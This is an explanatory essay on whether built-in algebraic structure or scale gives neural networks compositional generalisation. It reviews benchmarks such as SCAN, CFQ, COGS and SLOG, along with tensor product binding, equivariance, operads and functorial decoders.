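# Built-in Algebraic Structure or Scale: What Gives Neural Networks Compositional Generalisation

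## What compositional generalisation is and how it is tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs" on first hearing it, since the words and the way of combining them are the same. Linguists describe the difference between the two sentences in terms of roles and fillers. The agent (the one that chases) and the patient (the one chased) are roles, and "dogs" and "cats" are fillers. Understanding either sentence requires recording which filler occupies which role, which researchers call binding. An unordered list of the three words would not preserve this information.

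Artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind today's language models, do not obviously have this ability, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about how a network might gain it. Some would build an algebra of roles and rules of combination into the network. Others expect a large network to learn such structure on its own, given enough data.

The principle underneath is older than either camp. Linguists credit it to Gottlob Frege: the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. Richard Montague made the idea exact in 1970, and Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, restate his version. Suppose a grammar has an operation F that joins two expressions α and β into a longer one. The principle holds if there is a matching operation G on meanings such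 that

meaning(F(α, β)) = G(meaning(α), meaning(β)).

A mapping that preserves combination in this way is called a homomorphism. For example, in a toy language of commands, F could attach the word "twice" to a verb, and G would then repeat the verb's action. A learner that has this rule and knows "jump" can carry out "jump twice" without further examples.

Compositional generalisation covers two abilities. Systematicity is recombining familiar parts at the same depth of nesting, such as understanding "cats chase dogs" after learning "dogs chase cats". Productivity is handling deeper nesting than any training example had, as when a learner who has seen "Emma said that the cat danced" must interpret "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Deeper sentences are also longer, and some networks fail on length alone, so an apparent failure of productivity may be due to length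 rather than depth.

### Networks, training and inductive bias

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Wx + b). It multiplies x by a table of parameters W, adds further parameters b, and applies a simple non-linear function f, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the input to the next layer. Training data are examples, typically inputs paired with desired outputs. A training algorithm goes through them many times, adjusting the parameters slightly to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones.

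Virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A transformer turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention computes how much weight each position in the sentence gives the other positions. The layer adds the weighted mixture of their vectors to the position's own vector, then passes the sum through a small multilayer perceptron. No component is built to represent roles such as "agent" or "patient", so a transformer that keeps track of roles has learned to do so. Large models are usually pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of general text. Developers then adapt them to a task by further training, or by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives.

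Developers usually test a network on data set aside at random. This data resembles the training data, so a network can score well by relying on fairly shallow statistical patterns. Tests of compositional generalisation remove this resemblance by including every part in the training data but reserving certain combinations of parts for the test.

The training data therefore don't determine the answer. It depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) gives an example. Suppose phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as the object of a verb. A learner could infer that any noun phrase can take a modifier like "on the plate", or that only objects can. Both rules fit every training sentence, but they differ on "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase is the subject.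 How a learner handles that sentence depends on which rule its inductive bias favours.

The dispute is over where the right inclination should come from. A designer who knows the right structure beforehand can build it into the model as fixed rules, roles or symmetries. Rule-based parsers, as Kim and Linzen point out, generalise compositionally by design. Alternatively, a larger model with less built-in structure can learn it from more data, provided the data reveal it. Moisio and colleagues define "scale" in the conventional sense as the size of the training set, the amount of computation and the number of parameters. The transformer that Kim and Linzen trained had 9.5 million parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion.

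### Commands into actions: SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) opened the modern debate with SCAN, a small artificial language. The learner translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes `LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`, which means turn left twice to face the other way, jump, then walk three steps. The language has 13 words and 6 actions, and its grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

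The networks were recurrent, the standard choice for translation at the time. One network reads the command word by word and condenses it into a vector, and another generates the actions from that vector. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, with five runs each, on several splits of the data.

| Division of the data | What training lacked | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
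| Length | Every command needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" | Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "jump" | Every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random division was easy even with little data; one strong configuration reached about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands. The "jump" division made the paper famous. In training, the network saw "jump" alone many times, along with "run twice", "walk opposite left" and every other combination of the remaining verbs. It then had to translate commands such as "jump twice", and almost always failed. The same test with "turn left" went much better. Lake and Baroni suggest this is because the left-turn action also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". In training, the action `JUMP` appeared only in the translation of "jump" alone.

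The networks' internal vectors fit this account, since the vector for "jump" was not close to those of the other verbs. Measured by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, "run" scored 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, "run".

Lake and Baroni worried that a word shown only in isolation gives a learner too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some composed "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that knew the rule for "twice" would not have needed the extra examples, so the gradual rise suggests that the network benefited from greater coverage (how much of the space of combinations the training data touches) rather than from learning a rule. One network translated "jump right and turn left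 twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

The length result is harder to interpret because much, but not all, of the failure came from the network stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct answer length and forced the network to keep writing until it reached that length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

Standard models have since done far better on SCAN. Moisio and colleagues report that in a 2022 experiment, Patel and colleagues only added more verbs to the training data, and ordinary sequence models could then handle "jump". Pretrained models need hardly any SCAN data. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a compositional split of SCAN with a standard prompt and 99.7% with newer prompting methods. One of these methods, introduced in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in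 Large Language Models* (2022), has the model break a long command into shorter ones before translating them. Its prompt contains 14 worked examples, under 0.1% of the training data that earlier approaches used, according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). The 2018 scores apply to recurrent networks trained from scratch on very few verbs.

### Questions into database queries: CFQ

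Lake and Baroni chose by hand what to hold out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted to use a measure to make that choice. Their dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), pairs 239,357 English questions, largely about films and the people and companies behind them, with database queries written in SPARQL. The question "Was M0 a screenwriter" is paired with `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`, which counts the database entries that list M0 as a film writer. M0 stands in for a name, so the network does not also have to learn names.

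A program generated every question in the dataset from a fixed set of rules. The rules are the atoms and their combinations are the compounds. A learner might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar atoms into new compounds.

Keysers and colleagues measure how much the training and test distributions differ, separately for atoms and for compounds. If p is the share of an atom or compound in the training set and q is its share in the test set, they sum p^α · q^(1−α) over all atoms, or over all compounds, and subtract the total from 1. The resulting divergence is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution and 1 when they share nothing. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats both sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that whether a compound occurs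 in training matters much more than how often. For example, if a compound's training share is one in a thousand, the factor p^α is about 0.5 when α is 0.1, compared with about 0.03 when α is 0.5.

A search procedure then divides the data so that compound divergence is as high as possible while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. Three architectures, two of them transformers, scored above 97% on random divisions of CFQ and below 20% on the high-divergence ones, after training on about 96,000 examples each time. Compound divergence also predicted accuracy much better than differences in length did (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, against 0.11 to 0.22).

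### Sentences into logical forms: COGS and SLOG

Translating a sentence into a formal statement of who did what to whom is semantic parsing. CFQ is one kind of it. COGS, which Kim and Linzen designed to come closer to ordinary English, makes the roles themselves visible. The sentence "A hedgehog ate the cake" has the logical form

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

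The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". Here x1 is a hedgehog, x2 is an eating event, and x1 is the agent of that event. "Theme" is roughly the patient. In one test case, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject. The model is then tested on sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it has to mark the hedgehog as the theme.

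Lexical generalisation means handling a known word in a known construction where it has not appeared before. In COGS, 18 of the 21 cases test this. The other three test structural generalisation, where the construction or the depth of nesting is new. One puts phrases like "the cake on the table" in subject position. The other two are productivity tests, with nesting of depth 0 to 2 in training and 3 to 12 in the test. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test has 1,000 for each case. Kim and Linzen's recurrent networks and transformers scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the held-out combinations, with the structural cases at or near zero.

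Because lexical cases make up 86% of COGS, a model can post a high total while failing every structural case. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, built a successor out of 17 structural cases, three of them from COGS, and the systems they tried did much worse on it. Many of the new cases turn on gaps. In "the dog that Max held", the dog is the thing held, although it stands before the verb and the place after "held" is empty. Training includes "Emma saw the dog that Max held", and the test includes "The dog that Max saw ran":

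`*dog(x1); dog.nmod(x1, x4) AND see.agent(x4, Max) AND see.theme(x4, x1) AND run.agent(x5, x1)`

Here x1 is both the theme of the seeing and the agent of the running, and `nmod` ties the clause to the noun. Other cases put modified nouns in indirect-object position, put the gap in a position where it never appeared in training, or ask questions with kinds of verb that appeared only in statements during training. SLOG's training sentences have recursion depths of 0 to 2 and 4, and its test sentences have depths of 3 and 5 to 12. Sentence length cannot explain a model's failure at depth 3, since the model has already handled longer sentences.

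Later papers do not always describe SLOG's training set correctly. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), for example, describes it as identical to that of COGS, without relative clauses ("that Max held") or wh-questions. But Li and colleagues report that they sampled 10,607 new sentences, divided them 8:1:1 into training, validation and test portions, and merged these with the matching portions of COGS. They then added 200 free-standing noun phrases with modifiers, half of them with relative clauses, and 40 examples of bare verbs. The final training set has 32,755 examples, including relative clauses on direct objects and simple questions such as "Who ate a cake?" Without these, a model could not know how to write a relative clause in logical form, and SLOG would test guessing instead of recombination.

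Pretraining weakens this control. If a model has trained on a large share of the internet, its training data certainly includes relative clauses that modify subjects, and Li and colleagues concede that the model's success might reflect exposure instead of composition. Very deep nesting is the structure most likely to be missing from that data, because people hardly ever write it.

### What counts as a correct answer

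All four tests score by exact match, so an output with one wrong symbol counts as wrong. This is harmless for SCAN, because each command has a single correct translation. But a logical form can be written in several equivalent ways, since "A and B" means the same as "B and A" and variable names carry no meaning. The original COGS scoring still requires the output to match the reference symbol for symbol. For SLOG, Li and colleagues first sort the statements in both the output and the reference alphabetically and renumber the variables, so that formulas differing only in order or variable names count as equal.

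*ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of COGS's notation strongly affect how well models do. Moisio and colleagues report that just adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order in the training data raised transformers' score on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%. The models still failed on most of these cases, but a score of zero on COGS overstates the failure.

Researchers also disagree about whether the structural cases are fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that training data should show every operation with every kind of argument it will meet in the test, so that a learner with only a good lookup table could succeed. All three structural cases of COGS fail this standard. Moisio and colleagues reject it as too strict, because people readily understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met. That seems right if the aim is human-like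 generalisation. But because the training data leave the answer open, a low score means that the network generalised differently from a human reader, and it may not have missed anything in the data.

Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, also object that in SCAN, COGS and similar benchmarks the input already spells out the combination, so the model only has to interpret it. In their own task, a transformer is given two boards of digits and has to find a sequence of shifts, swaps and rotations that turns one into the other. The largest model they trained, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of ordinary test items but only 55.3% of items in which the moves interfere with one another, and the gap persisted at lengths the model had seen in training. When Qi and colleagues supplied every move except the last, the solve rate rose to roughly the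 ordinary level.

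## The case for building an algebra of roles into the network

The classic argument for built-in structure is almost thirty years older than SCAN. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionism was a research programme that aimed to explain thought with neural networks and without operations on structured symbols. They thought networks did not explain a plain fact about people.

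The ability to say one sentence comes with the ability to say related ones. Every native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily know one sentence without the other, since any page can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. A speaker who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, that "loves" is a transitive verb, and that a noun phrase followed by a transitive verb and another noun phrase makes a sentence can form all four sentences that these pieces allow, including "John loves John".

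They make the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in different arrangements. They expect this of animals too, and would find it strange if a creature could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical bet.

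Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run symbolic rules, as a computer's circuits do, but objected to networks that have no such rules and represent roles with features like "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient". If these features have no internal parts, "John-agent" is no more similar to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", and a network could easily have "John-agent" without "John-patient". A network that learned "hedgehog" in this way from a single COGS sentence, with the hedgehog as agent, would have no basis for interpreting "hedgehog" as the thing liked in another sentence.

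*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* therefore left connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* spells out. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, they have no adequate theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with syntax, they have no alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

### Rules that apply to everything

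The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the argument a more testable form. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) describes "algebraic rules", relations that hold for every value of a variable. For example, English forms the progressive of any verb by adding "-ing", so a reader who has never seen the verb "outgorbachev" can still produce "outgorbacheving".

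Marcus illustrates the point with a small puzzle. Someone sees that 1010 goes to 1010, 0100 to 0100, 1110 to 1110 and 0000 to 0000, and must say where 1111 goes. Nearly everyone answers 1111. Some networks answer 1110, which fits the examples equally well because the last digit was 0 in every one. This happens because standard training changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. If the last input is always 0, its weights never change, while the last output learns to stay at 0. A computer that copies a number does the same thing to every digit, so it doesn't matter which digits it has seen before.

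Marcus accepts that networks can follow rules. A network that gives a whole variable one input unit, and computes something like mx + b from it, can represent only rules of this kind, so it generalises them freely. If the variable is spread over many units, the network can represent the rule but doesn't have to. In his view, any network that represents the rule implements algebra rather than replacing it.

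Marcus's evidence that people have such rules early comes from an experiment with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga na ga") or ABB, then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables. They looked longer when a sequence broke the pattern they had heard, which suggests that they had learned something more general than the syllables. The experiment shows that this capacity needs little experience with the particular syllables, but not whether it is innate, a question Marcus left open.

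### The homomorphism equation and what it leaves open

Both arguments assume that the meaning of a whole comes from the meanings of its parts by a rule. The general form of Montague's equation allows any number of parts:

m(F(e₁, ..., eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), ..., m(eₖ))

- e₁ to eₖ are expressions, which may be words or longer phrases, and k is how many of them there are.
- F is an operation of the grammar that combines them into a larger expression.
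- m assigns each expression its meaning.
- G is the operation on meanings that matches F.

Each F has its own G, and the equation must hold for every expression F applies to. An algebra is a set together with operations on it, and the equation makes m a homomorphism from the algebra of expressions to the algebra of meanings. G takes only meanings as input, not words, so replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole.

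This looks like a strong requirement, but on its own it is not. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that any assignment of meanings can be encoded in a compositional one. For every assignment m there is another, μ, such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s),

where s.t is s joined to t. The new meaning of a word is a function, in effect a table that lists what to return for each thing the word might combine with. The entry for "high" can send "wall" to high wall and "seas" to open sea. This satisfies the definition even though the second entry has nothing to do with height. Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book passes too.

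A quicker way to get the same effect is to define the new meaning of an expression as the pair of its old meaning and the expression itself. This gives G access to the words, but no two expressions ever have the same meaning, which suggests that μ does not assign meanings in the ordinary sense. Kasmi and Pelletier, and separately Westerståhl, criticised Zadrozny's argument in 1998, and Lappin and Zadrozny replied in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. Either way, we learn little from a claim that a system is compositional unless we also know what the meanings contain and what kind of function G may be.

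Zadrozny's remedy is to restrict G to a stated class of functions, which he illustrates with decimal numerals. If a grammar builds a numeral from a shorter numeral followed by a digit, so that 327 is "32" and then "7", the value is always 10 times the first part plus the second, which is a simple polynomial. If the grammar puts the digit first, so that 327 is "3" and then "27", the multiplier for 3 depends on how many digits follow, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values works.

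Leading zeros show that the problem is not limited to polynomials. The second grammar allows "07", which has the same value as "7", but appending them to "3" gives 307 and 37, so no function of the two parts' values can give both results. A designer can fix this by including a numeral's length in its meaning along with its value. Whether a language counts as compositional therefore depends on what its designer includes in the meanings, and building in the wrong algebra can make the right answer impossible to produce.

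### Binding roles to fillers with vectors

To build such an algebra into a network, a designer needs a way to store roles and fillers as lists of numbers. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) provides one. Smolensky's work on it began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

If dog = (1, 2) and cat = (3, 1), adding the noun vectors gives (4, 3) for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so the sum does not encode who chased whom.

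Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector. Let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role and arrange the products in a table, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Mathematicians call this table the tensor product. Dog as agent gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and cat as patient gives the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). The representation of the sentence is the sum of its bindings:

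```
dogs chase cats      cats chase dogs
     1  3                 3  1
     2  1                 1  2
```

The two sentences now have different representations, and multiplying a table by a role vector recovers the filler of that role. Multiplying the first table by the agent vector (1, 0) gives its first column, (1, 2), which is dog. Multiplying it by the patient vector (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is cat. The same two multiplications on the second table give cat as agent and dog as patient.

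Smolensky proves that every filler can be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose patient were (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). The table for dogs chasing cats then has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by the agent vector gives (4, 3), the sum of dog and cat. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 2), which is exactly dog, because (1, −1) gives 1 when multiplied with agent and 0 when multiplied with patient. Each role has an "unbinding vector" of this kind. If the role vectors are at right angles to one another, each role's unbinding vector is the role vector itself, apart from a scaling factor.

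This answers the complaint about "John-agent". The agent vector is the same whoever the agent is, so any later step that reads the agent role works for a noun that has never been an agent before.

Smolensky wanted many soft constraints to act in parallel on representations that also had a symbolic description. He thought a network that was only a new way of running symbolic rules would be just as brittle as symbolic AI. Some connectionists expected a network with the right learning rule to find its own representations. Smolensky replied in 1990 that the learning rules of the time did not seem powerful enough, at least in the short term. He added that even if such learning became feasible, researchers would still need an analysis like his to explain how the network represents structure. Researchers have since looked for role bindings inside trained language models.

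The method uses a lot of memory. A structure with n independent roles needs role vectors at least n numbers long, and the full representation has that length times the length of the filler vectors. For trees, the roles are positions, and their number roughly doubles with each level. A binary tree ten levels deep has 1,023 positions, so with 64 numbers per word, one tree takes at least 65,472 numbers.

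### What a rule saves

The most practical argument for built-in structure is that it reduces how much a network has to learn. A language with 1,000 nouns, 100 verbs and sentences of the form subject, verb, object has 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million sentences. A learner that treated each sentence as a separate fact would have to learn all 100 million, and a training set the size of CFQ's, about 96,000 examples, would cover less than a tenth of one percent of them. A learner that has the rule needs to learn only about 1,100 word meanings. Adding one noun to the language creates 200,100 new sentences, and this learner can handle them all once it learns that noun. The "jump" test in SCAN measures whether a network can do this with a verb.

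The argument assumes that the rule is correct. A rule that always makes the first noun the agent would be wrong about "the cat was chased by the dog", and about any other sentence of that form, whatever its nouns and verb. An incorrect rule would therefore apply to 100 million sentences, just as a correct one would.

It also assumes that words keep their meanings from one sentence to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a word must make approximately the same contribution to each expression in which it occurs. They treat "kick the bucket" as an exception, and they defend the condition in harder cases by giving words richer meanings. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but on their account "good" means the same in both, roughly "answers to the relevant interest". That is plausible for "good", but if words in general need richer meanings, there is more to learn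 about each of them. In the limit, every word has a table like Zadrozny's entry for "high", and there is no longer any saving in what must be learned.

The calculation shows how much a rule helps a learner that has it, but it doesn't show that a designer must supply the rule. A network that discovered the rule from examples would benefit just as much afterwards. Marcus accepts that a system could learn to manipulate symbols in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a reply to the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning. He argues that something must be innate for any learning to happen, either symbol manipulation or whatever makes it learnable, and that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient. His best example is LeCun's own convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every place in an image and so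 don't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image.

### Five ways to build structure in

Designers have several ways to act on this argument, and these differ in how firmly they hold the network to the rule.

| Method | What the designer fixes | What training supplies | Can the trained model break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | The operations that combine meanings | Scores for choosing among them | No, though it can choose the wrong rule |
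| Vector binding and soft tree operations | How fillers attach to positions, and how trees come apart | Word vectors, and the choice of operations | Partly, by blending operations |
| Equivariance | Which changes to the input must change the output to match | Everything else | No, for the changes the designer listed |
| Separate modules | How the modules connect | What each module does | Not the connections, but a module can be wrong |
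| Auxiliary training losses | A penalty for departing from the rule | Everything else | Yes |

Grammar rules are the strictest kind of built-in structure. In the AM-Parser, for instance, a network scores the pieces of meaning and fixed operations assemble them. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*, call such systems hybrid, because the main computation is symbolic and the network only supplies its numbers. They argue that hybrids, like symbolic AI, are brittle and hard to scale. One hybrid, NQG, derives a grammar from the training data and passes the sentence to a pretrained language model when the grammar fails. The computation needed to derive the grammar grows polynomially with the size of the dataset and the length of the sentences, which limits NQG to smaller tasks.

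Soulos and colleagues instead carry out the symbolic operations on vectors. Their Sparse Differentiable Tree Machine builds on earlier work by Smolensky, who is one of its designers. It represents a sentence as a binary tree with a word vector at each filled position. Its three operations take a tree's left subtree, take its right subtree, and join two trees into a larger one. Early versions of the programming language Lisp were built on the same three operations.

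To use less memory than full tensor products need, the machine stores only the filled positions. It numbers each position so that the binary digits, read from right to left, give the path from the root: 0 means go left, 1 means go right, and the final 1 marks the end. Position 5 is 101 in binary, so it lies right and then left of the root. To take the left subtree, the machine keeps the positions whose last digit is 0 and deletes that digit, which takes hardly any computation. Position 2 (binary 10), for example, becomes position 1, the new root.

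A transformer decides which operation to apply to which trees. Because training needs a smooth function to adjust, the machine computes all three results at each step and adds them with weights that sum to 1. The operations are exact and separate the content of a tree from its shape, but the choice among them is learned in the ordinary way. Soulos and colleagues say that the design encourages compositional generalisation without strictly enforcing it. They report that the machine learned solutions that generalise on some tasks and had a transformer's usual difficulties on others.

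Equivariance takes a different approach. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that cognitive capacities always show "certain symmetries", and equivariance is a way to state a symmetry exactly. A function f is equivariant if, for each transformation T in some set, there is a matching transformation T′ of the outputs such that

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)).

Suppose T exchanges the words "run" and "jump" in a SCAN command, and T′ exchanges the actions `RUN` and `JUMP`. If a network is equivariant under these exchanges and translates "run twice" as `RUN RUN`, it must translate "jump twice" as `JUMP JUMP`, even if it has never seen "jump" in a longer command.

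Designers usually get this property by making weights equal. A layer with two inputs and two outputs normally has four weights. If the layer computes

y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and y₂ = bx₁ + ax₂,

it has two, and swapping the inputs swaps the outputs whatever a and b are. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary layer has a million weights, and a layer that treats every position alike still needs only two: one for a position's own input and one for all the others. Such a layer solves Marcus's puzzle from a single example. Learning that 0100 goes to 0100 sets a to 1 and b to 0, and 1111 must then go to 1111.

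The designer has to know which words can be exchanged. "Jump" can be swapped with "run" but not with "twice", and in a natural language the groups of interchangeable words are less clearly defined. Swapping words also never makes a command longer, so this kind of equivariance does not help with SCAN's length test.

With separate modules, each word or operation has its own small network, and a parse of the sentence determines how they are connected. Several of the recent algebraic proposals work this way. Auxiliary losses leave the architecture unchanged and add a penalty to the usual training error that grows as the network departs from the homomorphism equation. Roughly, if h(e) is the network's internal vector for the expression e, the penalty is the distance between h(F(e₁, e₂)) and G(h(e₁), h(e₂)), for some simple G. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization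 In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) defines a "homomorphism error" of this kind. In small transformers trained from scratch, the error predicted how well the models handled new combinations, and training them to reduce it improved their generalisation. The penalty only discourages departures on inputs that training covers, so it does not guarantee that the equation holds on others.

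### Operads and circuits

Some linguists and mathematicians think that the right algebra to build in is the grammar of human language, and that it can be written down exactly. *Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky, 2023) starts from Merge, which Chomsky's linguistics treats as the core operation of syntax. Merge joins two objects into one. The order of the two doesn't matter, but the grouping does, so joining "old" to the pair "men, women" differs from joining "women" to the pair "old, men". The results are binary trees whose branches have no left or right.

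In their model, unlike Smolensky's, syntax does all the computing. The space of meanings needs only a notion of which meanings lie near each other, and the structure of the syntax is enough to make meaning compositional. They state that theirs is not a tensor-product model. So advocates of building in an algebra disagree on which one, and that disagreement matters because of Zadrozny's theorem. Soulos and colleagues point out a common element, though. When their machine reads a plain sentence, the only operation it uses is joining two trees, which they compare to Merge.

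Marcolli, Huijbregts and Larson (2025), in *Hypermagmas and Colored Operads*, extend the algebra to argument roles, which linguists call theta roles. An operad is a collection of operations, each with several inputs and one output, with rules for using the output of one as an input to another. In a coloured operad, every input and output has a colour, and an output can be used as an input only where the colours match. The verb "eat", for example, can be an operation with one input for an agent and another for a theme. The paper shows that building every possible tree and discarding those whose colours clash gives the same result as checking the colours as the tree grows. It also relates the colours for argument roles to the colours that govern how phrases move within a sentence. A network designer could use these mathematical results about grammar to decide which bindings to allow, but the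 paper proposes no network and doesn't show whether one with these constraints would learn faster.

In *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, Bottman and Richardson use operads to test language models that have no such algebraic structure built in. They apply operads to the practice of splitting a hard question into easier ones. Each question template is an operation, and substituting an answer into the next question is composition. A consistent model should give the same final answer whether it works through every small step or takes some of them together. Across eight models and four sets of multi-step questions, this consistency correlated strongly with accuracy, while the more usual check of sampling several answers and comparing them did not.

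DisCoCirc, a proposal that people have turned into working models, converts a text into a circuit. Each person or object in the story is a wire, and each sentence adds a box that acts on the wires it mentions, so "Alice grabbed the milk" connects Alice's wire to the milk's. Grammar fixes the shape of the circuit, and training fills in the boxes. Because each word has its own box, the trained boxes can be combined into a circuit for a new story made of known words.

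Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, uses the framework to define compositional generalisation. The "compositional closure" of a set of training stories is all the stories that can be built from the boxes and rules needed to build that set. A model generalises compositionally if being right on the training stories ensures that it is right on the whole closure. Duneau distinguishes models that are compositional by construction from models that only behave as if they were, and ordinary neural networks could belong to the second kind. The definitions apply to a restricted part of English, without idioms or meanings that depend on context, and the counting argument needs the same restriction.

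The same paper compares two versions of DisCoCirc, one running on quantum circuits and one on classical neural networks, on simple stories from the question-answering benchmark bAbI. They scored within 5% of each other on longer stories and on substituted words, but at least 10% apart on recombining familiar parts. The neural version was more prone to overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely. Both versions have the grammar built in, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the grammar helped. The gap on recombination suggests that the grammar isn't sufficient, since two models with the same built-in grammar generalised differently.

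### Compositional generalisation as functoriality

The boldest recent claim is that compositional generalisation is itself an algebraic property of this kind. In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) argues that a decoder, the part of a network that produces the output, generalises compositionally only if it is a functor, meaning a mapping between two structured systems that preserves how things combine. In this case, a functor amounts to a homomorphism with an extra condition.

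The inputs are words made of letters, where each letter stands for a loop on a surface. The word "ab" means go round loop a and then loop b. Sargsyan requires that

D(w₁ · w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂),

so the decoder D must give the same result whether it handles two words together or handles each alone and joins the outputs. It must also respect the laws of the surface. On a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, "ab" and "ba" are equivalent, because one path can be smoothly deformed into the other.

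Sargsyan's "transport decoder" has a small network for each letter and joins their outputs end to end. It satisfies the equation for every setting of its parameters, and the proof is short because the joining step involves no learning. Sargsyan also proves that no decoder that relies on softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, can satisfy both conditions exactly. Attention lets every position use the letters at all the others, so when such a decoder processes w₁ followed by w₂, its output for w₁ depends on the particular letters in w₂. The two conditions together allow that output to depend only on what w₂ means.

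The theorem rules out exact agreement, but a network can still come arbitrarily close to a rule. The comparison between the two designs is also uneven, because the theorem about attention requires identical outputs for equivalent words, whereas the transport decoder meets its version of the condition only up to a smooth deformation. Joining segments in the order of the letters gives different paths for "ab" and "ba", which are equivalent only up to deformation. On the torus, Sargsyan tested a version that uses only the number of times each letter occurs, so that experiment does not test word order.

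The experiments use the torus, the Klein bottle, and a pair of circles joined at a point. On the Klein bottle, going round one loop reverses the direction of the other. Each network learned from words of at most two letters and then drew loops for words of up to ten. Sargsyan measured the average distance between each drawn segment and the correct one.

| Error on ten-letter words | Best functorial decoder | Best other decoder |
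|---|---|---|
| Torus | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Two circles | 0.054 | 0.297 |
| Klein bottle | 0.82 | 1.76 |

The transport decoder did this with 170,000 parameters, compared with 585,000 for the transformer on the torus. For ten-letter words on the two circles, the transformer put 14% of segments on the correct circle, while the transport decoder put all of them there. The extra condition helped on the Klein bottle, where an additional network that learned the reversal cut the error from 1.52 to 0.82 on words that use it and made almost no difference on other words.

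The theory is less successful at predicting how error changes with word length. The transport decoder draws each segment independently, so its error per segment should stay constant as words get longer. It was roughly constant on the torus, but on the two circles it rose from 0.002 for two letters to 0.054 for ten. This 27-fold rise is close to the 30-fold rise of a recurrent network on the same task, although the transport decoder started from a much lower error.

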